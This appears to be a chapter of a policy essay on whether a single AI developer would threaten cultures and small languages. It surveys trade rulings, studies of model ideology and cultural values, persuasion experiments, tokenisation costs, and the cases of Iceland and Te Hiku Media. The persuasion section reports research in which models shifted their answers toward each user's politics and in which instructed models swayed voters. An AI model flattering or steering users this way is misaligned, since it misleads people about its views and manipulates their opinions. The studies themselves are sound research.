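*China – Audiovisuals* (2009) concerned China's rule that only approved state-owned companies could import films, books and recordings. These companies were meant to screen the material for harm to public morals. The WTO did not question China's power to review content, but it ruled against the import monopoly because officials could review the same material themselves, whoever imported it. China also referred to UNESCO's texts on cultural diversity, but this did not change the outcome. In 2012, China agreed to raise the number of foreign films admitted each year on revenue-sharing terms from 20 to 34.

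Under these rulings, a government that pays for an Icelandic model, or sets standards for every AI tutor used in its schools, is in a stronger legal position than one that bans foreign models and admits similar domestic ones. Much would depend on whether trade lawyers classify a chatbot as an audiovisual service or a computer service, because the European Union promised access to its market for computer services but made no promises about audiovisual ones.

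### The quarrel over news

In the 1970s, governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America complained that a handful of Western agencies supplied most of the world's foreign news. They said the agencies reported little from poor countries except wars and disasters, and ignored the worth of those countries' cultures. This complaint is close to what Taylor calls misrecognition.

UNESCO appointed a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride, which published *Many Voices, One World* in 1980. The commission argued that a mainly one-way flow of news and entertainment could impose foreign values and habits of consumption, and it recommended national cultural policies and stronger local media. Jakhu (1981), in *Direct Broadcasting*, quotes its finding that fear of satellite television had "stimulated the demand for a balanced flow of information".

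Western governments and publishers suspected that officials would use the idea of balance to justify censorship. The commission itself had warned against licensing journalists, but many of the governments demanding change already controlled their own press. This dispute was part of the reason the United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain left a year later.

The remedy was mainly local production. Non-aligned countries had set up a pool in 1975 through which their national news agencies exchanged reports, and UNESCO created a programme to finance local media. Much of the pool's material was official announcements, editors abroad used little of it, and the large Western agencies kept their lead. Al Jazeera, which Qatar founded in 1996, had far more effect on where Arabs got their news. It had generous state funding, but it also broadcast arguments that viewers could not hear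 on their own national channels.

### Where AI differs

A country that limits American films loses some entertainment, but one that refuses a single developer's general-purpose model may also lose help with medical research, tax administration and engineering, because the same weights serve all these purposes. The closest precedents are probably disputes over technical standards, such as how computers encode East Asian characters, in which a country could not simply import less of the disputed product.

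Quotas are also difficult to apply to AI models. An official can count the days on which a cinema shows Korean films, or watch a film before its release. A model writes a new answer for each user, and nobody can say what it would mean for 40 per cent of its answers to be Icelandic. A government could test samples of answers or require certain texts in the training data, but it would then be regulating what a model tends to write, whereas film rules apply to finished works.

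Subsidy and local production have the best record among the remedies, and both relied on a country's freedom to make its own alternatives. Nobody in these disputes proposed to abolish that freedom. France could always make more films, and India could start its own channels. Under a single developer, a country could still pay for local texts, smaller models and local customisation, but it could not train a competing advanced model.

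None of the instruments discussed here creates a duty to accept a foreign AI model or a specific right to refuse one. That includes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where no treaty applies, a state may generally decide what its schools and offices use, subject to its citizens' rights. It may also train whatever models it likes. Under MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, only states that joined would lose this freedom to train models, because a treaty does not bind other states without their consent. Members could still put heavy pressure on states that stayed out.

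A state that had joined would probably fail if it argued that the treaty was void for violating self-determination, which many international lawyers consider one of the few rules that no treaty may override. The state would have consented to the treaty, and no court has held that the right to self-determination covers the training of AI models.

A government worried about its culture would do better to negotiate an exemption before signing a trade agreement. Canada did so in its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, which exempted cultural industries from most of its rules. In return, the United States gained the right to retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect whenever Canada used the exemption.

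## Do AI systems carry their developers' values, and do users take them on?

Governments that restricted foreign films and satellite channels assumed that foreign works carry foreign values and that audiences absorb some of them. Steps 1 and 2 of the cultural objection are the same claims applied to AI models. Researchers know much more about what models output than about how they affect users, because they can test a model with thousands of questions in a day but need years to find out whether a population has changed.

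### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually broad test of step 1. The team had 19 models describe 3,991 politically important people, rather than asking the models for opinions outright, since few users do that and the answers vary with the wording. More than half of the people were politicians or soldiers, and the rest included activists, judges, writers and economists. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The team questioned each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supported.

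The researchers first gave a model a plain request that a pupil or journalist might make, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the reply to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The score therefore reflects the tone of an ordinary description. Claude, for example, rated its own account of Snowden as neutral.

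To turn these scores into an ideological profile, the team labelled each person with the causes he or she had supported or opposed. The 61 labels included one for supporters of the European Union and another for its opponents. The team then averaged each model's scores for each label. A model that describes trade unionists more favourably than nationalists will have a different profile from one that does the reverse, even if neither states an opinion.

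How favourably a model described people clearly depended on its developer's region. Western models described champions of human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than other models did, and Marxists less favourably. Chinese models were especially negative about critics of the People's Republic. Models from the two Arab countries differed most from the rest and gave less favourable accounts of campaigners for equality and human rights.

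The language of the question had a similar effect. Models described supporters of the People's Republic more favorably in Chinese and were more critical of the West in Russian, while their answers in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another. The two effects added up when the team compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while the Chinese models were mostly more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

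Models from different developers in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and environmental protection, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable towards people who had worked for disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable towards advocates of central planning. Describing an American model as carrying American values is therefore too simple, since Americans hold differing values and American companies' models differ too.

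Each model graded its own writing, so a model that scores itself too generously could appear warmer than it is. The researchers subtracted the average score for each region and language, which corrects for general leniency but not for leniency towards one kind of person. Their list also contains too many Americans and too few Africans. The models date from 2024 and are several generations behind those people now use.

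Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they train their models. One case suggests that later training can matter a great deal. A Saudi company built Silma from one of Google's openly available Gemma models, yet Silma ended up at the opposite end of the main ideological scale from Google's own Gemini. Tijl De Bie, a member of the team, thinks the effects may be fairly small in isolation but substantial at the scale these models will be used (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

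### Debate statements in English and Chinese

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) also found that the developer's country made a difference, but they found a much smaller effect of language. They took 281 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", from Kialo, a website for structured debates. Two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) set out the arguments for and against each statement and then agreed or disagreed with it, once in English and once in Chinese.

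The researchers scored the answers on six dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures. One dimension is how readily people accept unequal power, and another is how far they put the individual before the group. An answer in favor of banning unpaid internships, for instance, lowered a model's score on acceptance of unequal power. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in surveys.

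That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. When the researchers counted every relevant statement, the pattern was less consistent. On a scale from −2 to 2, DeepSeek scored −0.43 for acceptance of unequal power in Chinese, which makes it more egalitarian than GPT in English, at −0.10. Qwen stayed close to the Chinese survey pattern. The four models had also together classified the statements by dimension, although human checkers agreed with about 95 per cent of a sample of the classifications.

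Changing the language significantly changed GPT's scores on two dimensions and DeepSeek's on two, in the statistical sense. Most other scores did not change significantly. DeepSeek was more egalitarian in Chinese than in English, so the language did not simply bring out the values of the country where people speak it.

The two studies' results on language may differ because the models were given different tasks. To describe a Hong Kong activist in Chinese, a model has to use set phrases and judgements that it learned largely from Chinese texts, many of them published under censorship. Weighing both sides of a proposal is closer to what developers train models to do in post-training, and habits learned at that stage may carry over across languages. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving the same models both tasks.

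The smaller study, by Negru and colleagues, could also have missed a real effect. It had only 24 statements on long-term orientation and 48 on indulgence, whereas Buyl and colleagues compared thousands of descriptions. Negru and colleagues also used Google Translate for the Chinese versions and had no Chinese speaker check them.

### The map of national values

Other researchers compare models with whole populations. They usually rely on the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world for decades, and on a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from its results. The map condenses answers to ten questions, on topics such as trust, God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression"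 values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life.

In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions and compared their answers with those of people in 107 countries. When the prompt named no nationality, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

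Later work has mostly confirmed this lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four Chinese models, were in its self-expressive half. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) tested five American models by telling them to answer as members of 234 occupations. Their answers as auditors and intelligence analysts were more secular and less self-expressive than their answers as dancers and librarians, but most answers stayed in the Western part of the map.

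Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to predict how a population would answer, and compared the predictions with survey results from 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the predictions missed the real countries by an average of 0.49 to 0.62 units on the paper's version of the map. A prediction at the centre of the map would have missed by an average of 0.40 units, so these models' picture of a typical adult is skewed.

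Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. Claude, GPT and Qwen still overstated how much people in those countries value self-expression, and Qwen, the Chinese model, did so the most. Gemini showed no such bias.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found something similar when they told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. Their measure divides a country's distance from the world average by the models' error, so a model that always gave the world average would score 1. Across all ten models, the United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87. The Chinese models imitated Americans better than the American models did. The study tested only imitation, however, and a model may reproduce one country's habits most accurately without recommending them to everyone.

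A Chinese model can lean towards the West on family and religion yet towards Beijing on Hong Kong, most likely because the two tendencies enter at different stages. Attitudes to religion or child-rearing appear throughout the worldwide, largely English-language text on which nearly every developer trains. A government can much more easily identify a few hundred sensitive people and topics, which companies can then address through data filtering and post-training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models of different origins cluster more tightly than any human population, which would also fit this explanation.

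Step 1 of the objection is therefore well supported, but the values are only partly the developers' own, because a model can pick up values from its training data that its developer may not share or even know about. This makes little difference to someone in Cairo or Jakarta, who can object to values that are not her own, whoever holds them. It also means that a single developer with entirely good intentions could still spread one region's outlook.

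### Can a questionnaire measure a model?

To measure how unreliable these surveys are, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded how much each model's answer to each question varied between identical runs and across 30 versions of the instructions. They added the two figures and divided the sum by the variation between different models' average answers. Suppose a model rates abortion on a ten-point scale, and its answers vary by 0.4 points between runs and 0.8 between wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

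Making the instructions friendlier or more combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 would not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, which its developers had adapted for Arabic speakers, would not answer the one on national pride. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) shows that an early Google model's answers about religion depended on whether the question asked how important or how unimportant religion was.

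These results are a good reason to distrust any claim that one model is slightly more Western than another. They weaken the finding of a common lean much less, because the ratio compares models only with each other. If all twelve gave nearly the same answer, the differences between them would be tiny and the ratio high, however far that answer was from what most Egyptians think. A more serious problem for that finding is that Nguyen and Ahmad, like Tao and colleagues, asked every question in English, so part of the lean may come from the language.

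A model can have leanings even if its answers are inconsistent. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang found that chat models changed their answers on euthanasia but were steady on women's rights, and that the 84 people they tested showed a similar pattern.

Models also often agree with whoever is asking. According to Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026), all 21 models in one test shifted their answers towards the user's own political leaning. A model that agrees with everyone spreads fewer foreign opinions than a survey of its answers suggests, and may instead harden the opinions users already have. The effect is weaker when users reveal little about what they think, as when a ten-year-old asks who a politician was.

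The surveys also cover only part of a culture, since ten questions about values leave out humour, manners and much else. Hofstede's dimensions began with surveys of IBM employees around 1970. National averages hide disagreement within a country, so an answer that matches the Indian average may suit neither a Kerala communist nor a Gujarati shopkeeper.

The longer questionnaires do capture real differences, though. In *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues trained a simple program to predict a person's country from all their survey answers. It was right 89 per cent of the time for people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

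Even a model that matches a national average can give an outdated picture. Daryani and colleagues found that, on average, the models' answers best matched surveys taken between 4.5 and 7 years before the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the movement. The models did worst with the six countries whose values had turned back towards where they had been. The four models reproduced these reversals in only four of 24 cases. Scheffler thinks people keep a tradition alive by changing it, and a model may be slow to reflect those changes.

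### What AI suggestions do to writing

Step 2 requires evidence about people. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 Indians and 29 Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore as they typed.

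The model's most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas, although it had no instruction to favour any culture. It could adapt to an Indian context once the writer supplied one. On average, Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions per task and Americans accepted 19 per cent. About 53 per cent of the Indians' finished text came from the model, compared with 42 per cent of the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans', and some Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

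Both groups also finished faster, the Indians by 35 per cent and the Americans by 30 per cent, though chance could explain the difference between the groups. The Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is partly because the Indians had to correct the model more often, but their evidence is weak. Indians altered a suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks and Americans in 59.4 per cent, and each figure has a sampling error of more than four percentage points. The difference looks statistically significant in the paper only because the test treats 100 random redraws of the same essays as independent observations.

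The main result is easier to believe, but it concerns texts. If GPT-4o supplies half the words in both groups' essays, the essays will become more alike even if nobody's tastes have changed. The experiment did not test whether the Indian participants would still write differently later without the model. But texts are part of a culture. If enough Indian advertisements, school essays and news stories changed in this way, readers would see India portrayed as more American, whatever the writers privately thought.

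*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) reports experiments with 347 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote comments in online disputes about homosexuality and Islam, and a model rewrote the comments to make them more constructive. The rewriting weakened conservative values such as tradition and strengthened benevolence and concern for all people. Readers who opposed same-sex marriage or disliked Islam felt that the original comments were closer to their own values, while supporters of gay people and Muslims preferred the rewritten ones. Many people would welcome gentler comments about minorities, but the model changed the values the comments expressed as well as their tone, and some writers might not have noticed.

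### Changing people's minds

Writing with a biased model can also affect the writer's opinions. In Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side argued more often for that side and moved towards it in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 2,582 people and several social issues. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not remove the effect.

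The researchers in both experiments deliberately made the assistant one-sided. The cultural objection is mainly about unintended leanings, which fewer experiments test. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with ordinary models over five exchanges. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The conversations took place during an unusual campaign, and the voters may have responded to the facts they heard as much as to any slant.

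Models instructed to persuade can have larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

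*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest study. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and instructions to the model by up to 27 per cent, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained.

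These experiments show what a developer could do if it wanted to change opinions. The potential for abuse would be alarming if the developer had no competitors, but an honest developer's models might have much weaker effects. The participants were also adults giving their views on one issue at a time. Attitudes to parents, God or the nation are more deeply held than a preference about tax policy, and may be harder to change. Children may be easier to influence than adults, but none of these experiments followed children through years of schooling.

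### From one conversation to a culture

A short experiment reveals little about the long-run effect of repeated conversations. Suppose one conversation moves a person's view by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 per cent of the change remains after a month. If she has one such conversation every month, and each has the same effect, the total change approaches 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points. If she has one every day, with the same rate of forgetting, about 97 per cent of the change remains from one day to the next, and the total approaches roughly 100 points, the whole length of the scale.

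The second figure is not credible, because people who hear the same argument every day get bored with it, meet opposing views or have already shifted as far as they will. But an experiment with a single conversation cannot show where between 5 and 100 the effect would stop.

Studies of television followed people for longer. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Jensen and Oster compared Indian villages that received cable television between 2001 and 2003 with villages that did not. After cable arrived, women became less likely to prefer sons or to say that a husband may beat his wife. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas reached by the Globo network, whose soap operas featured many small families. Media can evidently change important attitudes and habits within a few years. But much of this influence came from each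 country's own cities, and many of the women may have welcomed it.

Such effects will be harder to detect from AI. Between about 1999 and 2023, nearly all of the 40 countries Daryani and colleagues studied moved towards secular and self-expression values, and almost all of that movement happened before chatbots were common. Most models also lean towards self-expression, so if Indonesia scores higher on it in the next survey, the rise could be a continuation of that trend rather than an effect of AI.

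Better evidence would come from places that adopt the same model at different times, as the Indian villages did with cable. Researchers could interview the same people every year, along with neighbours who do not use the model, and check whether users move towards the positions its answers favour. They could also compare people's views before and after a developer changes the model's specification. If a new version gave clearly different answers about the care of ageing parents, and heavy users' views then shifted the same way while other people's did not, the model would be the most likely cause.

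The most direct test would be a trial in schools. A ministry could give 100 randomly chosen schools an unmodified foreign AI tutor, and another 100 a version of the same tutor with local examples and a local outlook. Both groups would have equally good help with mathematics, so differences in what the pupils read, how they spoke and what they believed after five years would probably come from the cultural content. A third group of schools without any AI tutor would show whether the local version had changed the pupils too.

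## What would a single developer do to smaller languages?

Language should be treated separately from values, because an AI tutor that speaks faultless Slovene can still teach from American examples, and one that speaks it clumsily may suit its pupils' outlook well. A developer can harm a language without having any opinion about how its speakers should live, by serving their language so badly, or charging so much for it, that they use English instead.

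### Shares of the training data

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the shares of 30 languages in a 2026 edition of the archive. English makes up 41.06 per cent, German 5.98 per cent, Icelandic 0.038 per cent and Fijian 0.0001 per cent. A model using this mix would be trained on more than a thousand English pages for every Icelandic one.

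A language's share of web text depends little on how many people speak it. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and Icelandic about 370,000, yet Icelandic's share is nearly four times Tagalog's because Filipinos write much of their web content in English.

To measure the effect on quality, Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then checked how much of the meaning survived. Scores closely followed the logarithm of a language's share, with a correlation of 0.86. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent helps a language roughly as much as going from 1 to 10 per cent. A single developer could therefore give small languages far more weight with almost no loss of quality in English, if enough good text exists, since repeating the same few thousand Fijian pages helps much less than adding new ones.

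### What a sentence costs

Tokens determine how much text fits into one conversation and what it costs. Developers usually build a tokeniser's list of tokens by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, text in a rarer script stays split into small pieces.

English sentences in a standard collection of translated sentences average 21 words. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per English word, so a sentence of that length needs about 26 tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) found that the same tokeniser needs 5.91 times as many tokens per sentence for Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, or about 154. The consequences below assume a price of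 2.50 dollars per million tokens and room for 128,000 tokens in one conversation.

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 26 | 154 |
| Cost of reading a million such sentences | $65 | $385 |
| Sentences that fit in one conversation | about 4,900 | about 830 |

Falling prices shrink both bills but leave the ratio between them unchanged. The model also takes longer to write an answer in Amharic, because it produces one token at a time and Amharic text needs more tokens.

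Scripts are only part of the explanation. Yoruba uses Latin letters with extra marks, yet Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* that programming lessons in Yoruba took 2.37 times as many GPT-4o tokens as in English.

The effect would depend largely on what the developer chose to include. When OpenAI changed its tokeniser in 2024, a greeting in Gujarati fell from 145 tokens to 33, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, but Microsoft found no improvement for Manipuri, another Indian language. Somide found that Amharic needed 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with OpenAI's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many with the one in Google's Gemma 4. For N'Ko, a West African script, the ratio was 8.73 with Gemma and 5.96 with Alibaba's Qwen 3. Today an Ethiopian ministry can choose Gemma and a publisher of N'Ko books can choose Qwen. Under a single developer,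 both would depend on the same decision about which scripts to give space in the tokeniser.

A model can process a language in few tokens and still perform poorly in it, and a better tokeniser cannot make up for a lack of training text. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no significant link between token counts and GPT-4o's accuracy. Wolof needed only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o averaged 37 per cent on three tests in the language, compared with 59 per cent in Amharic.

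### Do models work in English internally?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied how models process sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after any of its many layers of calculation into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For words that carried much of the meaning, the state was closest to English at first and moved to the other language only in later layers. The researchers could also steer a model's output by altering its internal state, and this worked better when they derived the alteration from English text.

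English has this role because of the training data. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes earlier work on models trained on Japanese and English, whose internal states leaned towards Japanese. The middle layers may not use any particular language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that the internal steps followed a similar course in every language tested, though widely used languages stayed closer to English. It also cites evidence that the middle layers are largely language-independent. The logit lens can show only words in the model's vocabulary, so a concept that belongs to no language may look English because English has the most tokens. The steering result is harder to explain this way.

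Even if a model has an English bias, English assumptions may not affect its answers. Korean, for example, uses different words for an older brother depending on whether a brother or a sister is speaking. A model that relied on the English word internally might lose the distinction or recover it from the rest of the sentence, and only tests of its Korean can show which happens.

### How large is the gap in quality?

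In the translation test by Burkert and colleagues, models preserved much less of the meaning in languages with little text online. The gap is still large but has narrowed with successive model releases.

Developers differ greatly in how well their models handle smaller languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), a similar test from April, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on well-served languages and 79.4 on poorly served ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the poorly served languages. Newer models have since replaced both, but the 15-point gap between them shows how much a small language could gain or lose depending on which developer received the monopoly.

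Fluent translation can conceal a weak grasp of grammar. Linguists working with Burkert and colleagues wrote 100 sentences in each language, half of them with a mistake, and asked models to find the faulty ones. One Finnish sentence used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan", and three of five models accepted it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The linguists had deliberately kept sentences that at least two models misjudged, so everyday performance is better than this. But the models' mistakes were mostly accepting bad sentences, which is a serious fault in a program that corrects pupils' essays.

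AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven agents in ten other languages and found that their success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. The gap was no smaller for larger models. This is compatible with the progress in translation, because using tools is a different skill, and newer models may improve through better data even if size alone doesn't help.

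### Bad text and departing speakers

Poor models can also damage the text that later models learn from. Wikipedia is one of the largest online sources in many small languages, and people who do not speak those languages have filled some editions with machine translations. Jacob Judah of MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, deleted most of it and later asked Wikipedia to close it, and its language committee agreed. A developer that trains on such pages teaches its next model the previous one's mistakes. A single developer would at least have a strong reason to filter out those pages, since no rival would supply better Greenlandic.

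Speakers may also switch languages. Van Parijs's account of how people choose a common language applies to a conversation with a machine, so an Icelander with good English will communicate best in English with a model whose Icelandic is shaky. If millions of questions about homework, health and work move to English, fewer people will need or invent Icelandic words for these subjects. Better Icelandic from the model would remove this reason to switch.

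Evidence that AI is already causing such a shift is thin. In an interview reposted as *Icelandic is in danger of dying out because of AI*, Iceland's former prime minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir warned that AI and English-language media endanger Icelandic. But much of her complaint concerns the English that surrounds young people on social media, which predates chatbots.

### Iceland's bargain with OpenAI

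Iceland chose to improve a foreign model. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, the language company Miðeind first tried to adapt GPT-3 with 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the results were disappointing. GPT-3 still gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name as "Donaldi Kjáni", or Donald the Fool. GPT-4 gave the correct name, Andrés Önd, but made grammatical mistakes and sometimes wrote Icelandic that read like a translation. Forty volunteers then chose the best of four GPT-4 answers and edited it, and OpenAI used their corrections in further training. It said that as few as 100 examples could produce results but conceded that errors remained after the first round.

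This is a company's account of its own product, but its comparison with GPT-3 shows that a much better general model made local effort more useful. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who headed Iceland's language technology centre, gave another reason for the partnership: Icelandic had to be in the software people used every day, not just in separate Icelandic programs.

Few small countries could afford to build an equivalent model. Gordon (2026), in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*, reports that the Hong Kong company Votee trained its Cantonese model for about 250,000 dollars, while the leading American developers spend tens of billions. Ten billion dollars would be about 27,000 dollars per Icelander. Countries can share the cost, as in TrustLLM, an 11-partner project to build a model for Germanic languages, but according to Miðeind, that project's budget was only seven million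 euros. A single developer with a duty to serve every member could spend more on Icelandic than Icelanders could.

Icelanders still disagree about whether such help is enough. ChatGPT is the most popular model among those who use AI in Icelandic, Sigurbjörnsdóttir reports in *ChatGPT trónir á toppnum* (2026), and most people use Google's translator even though they do not consider it the best. Haukur Arnþórsson argues in *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* (2026) that the state must create its own language model. According to Hafsteinn Einarsson's *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* (2026), the culture minister, Logi Einarsson, has defined AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to develop, host and influence the technology. The partnership with OpenAI gave Iceland some influence but did not let it host or develop GPT-4.

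Iceland's bargaining position could also weaken under a monopoly. In 2023 OpenAI had competitors and could use Icelandic to advertise what its model could do. A single developer would have less reason to work with volunteers in Reykjavík unless its treaty required it to.

### Why Te Hiku Media kept its recordings

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser, partly to transcribe its archive of elderly native speakers. It refused to sell the recordings to outside firms.

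Te Hiku's leaders refused partly because New Zealand schools had once beaten children for speaking Māori, and they did not want foreign companies to profit by selling the language back to those children's descendants. They also regard themselves as guardians of the recordings, not owners, so their licence requires that any use benefit Māori. A foreign program with poor pronunciation could also mislead the many people who learn Māori as adults and have few native speakers to correct them.

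In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) call a similar idea "semantic sovereignty", meaning a community's right and ability to ensure that digital systems represent its language, culture, values and knowledge accurately and fairly. They want speakers to help decide what a model treats as harmful or acceptable. They admit that authoritarian governments could use the same idea to enforce conformity.

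Semantic sovereignty combines two aims that can conflict, accuracy and control. Iceland gave its corrections to OpenAI to improve accuracy, while Te Hiku gave up the chance of better foreign products to keep control. Their circumstances also differ, since Icelandic has the support of a state and Māori speakers are a minority in an English-speaking country.

Refusal gave Te Hiku only partial control. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained partly on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. Te Hiku's own recogniser still gave Māori an alternative, and programs that small would remain lawful under both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI.

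### The precedent of Unicode

The Unicode standard gives each written character a number so that computers can exchange text. Its first design had room for only 65,536 characters. China, Japan and Korea had national standards, each with thousands of characters of Chinese origin, many of them shared. In the early 1990s the Unicode Consortium, whose members were mostly American companies, and an international standards body merged these characters into one set of 20,902, with help from experts in the region. The character for "bone", 骨, has one number, although a small inner part sits on opposite sides in mainland Chinese and Japanese printing.

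Some Japanese writers and engineers objected that foreigners were deciding which differences in Japanese script mattered in Unicode. Japanese text could appear in Chinese shapes on some computers, and people with unusual surnames might be unable to write them correctly. Defenders replied that Japan's own standard also merged variants, and that Unicode kept characters separate if a national standard already did.

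The usual remedy is to label a document as Japanese so that the computer displays it in a Japanese font. For finer differences, a writer can add an invisible marker after a character to select a registered variant. Katsushika ward in Tokyo and the city of Katsuragi, for example, begin their names with different forms of the same character. Japan adopted Unicode almost everywhere, so later customisation largely worked. But it fails when a program drops the marker or cannot identify the language, and people with unusual names then have to notice and fix the problem. In 1996 Unicode made room for more than a million characters, but the merged characters stayed merged because too many documents already relied on them.

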